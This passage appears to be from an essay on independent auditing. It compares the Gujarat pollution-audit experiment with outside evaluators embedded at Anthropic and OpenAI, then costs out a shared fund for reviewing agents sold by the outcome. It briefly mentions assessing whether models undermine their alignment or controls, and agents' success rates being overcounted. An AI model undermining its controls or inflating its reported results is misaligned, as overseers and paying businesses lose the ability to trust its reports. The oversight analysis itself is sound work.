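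The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract more clients without random assignment. They also have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but they did not randomise it separately.

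Pollution is easier to check than some agents' work. A second technician can measure the same chimney within days, whereas two experts may disagree about a research report. A refund is easier to check than a report because a second reviewer can look up the same payment record. The experiment also leaves open who should fund a permanent scheme, because the researchers had raised the money for the central pool themselves.

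### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies have recently given some outside assessors much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

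Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic, which come mainly from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
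|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
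| Disclosing the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Transluce may say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list refused requests for access |
| Payment | None for METR's November report, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space |

The payment terms for METR's November report come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

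NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will see them.

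An unpaid evaluator can still have reasons to please the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Auditors in Gujarat who wanted a plant's business the following year were in a similar position, although they also needed the plant's money.

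Deep access can also produce findings that nobody else can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment began in August, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one the company announced in October.

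The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said Anthropic could not share the redacted material with the committee because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

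Anthropic has closer financial ties with the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly to test its newest models and their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This shared business gives Accenture a reason to avoid a damaging verdict. Anthropic acknowledged that money from a common pool or a government would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither source existed yet.

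The use of independent evaluators may spread. Anthropic and other AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

These assessors examine models and the companies' own controls, not whether a particular refund arrived or how many of Fin's resolutions were real. A company could pass such an assessment and still report an inflated success rate, because a safe, well-monitored agent can fail at ordinary tasks. A judge of individual tasks needs different access, mainly to trajectories, payment records and a fair sample of cases. The terms on redaction and disclosure could be reused more easily, since a shop or vendor could also try to suppress an unwelcome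 success rate.

### Sharing the cost of a judge

The Gujarat design suggests a shared fund for reviewing agents that vendors sell by the outcome. The vendor and the businesses that use its agent could both pay into it, since the vendor gains if successes are overcounted and the businesses gain if they are undercounted. An organisation that neither side controls would assign reviewers at random and pay them a flat fee for each case. It would also have a second reviewer repeat a random fifth of the reviews without knowing the first verdict. Nobody has tested this arrangement on agents.

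Independent review could cost too much for a single shop. Reviewing 200 conversations, and 40 of them a second time, would cost $4,800 at $20 per review. That is almost as much as the $4,950 the shop would pay for 5,000 resolutions in a month.

Reviewing a sample drawn from all of a vendor's customers would cost little relative to the vendor's fees. Stripe reports that Fin resolves more than one million conversations a week, which would bring in about $990,000 at $0.99 each. Reviewing 1,000 of these conversations, and 200 of them a second time, would cost $24,000, or about 2.4% of one week's fees. If the true success rate were about 85%, the sample would estimate it to within about 2 percentage points.

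The fund would also need many businesses to agree to share their conversations, customer data and payment records. The overall rate could be misleading for any one business. A shop whose customers mostly ask for refunds may see far more failures than one whose customers ask about opening hours.
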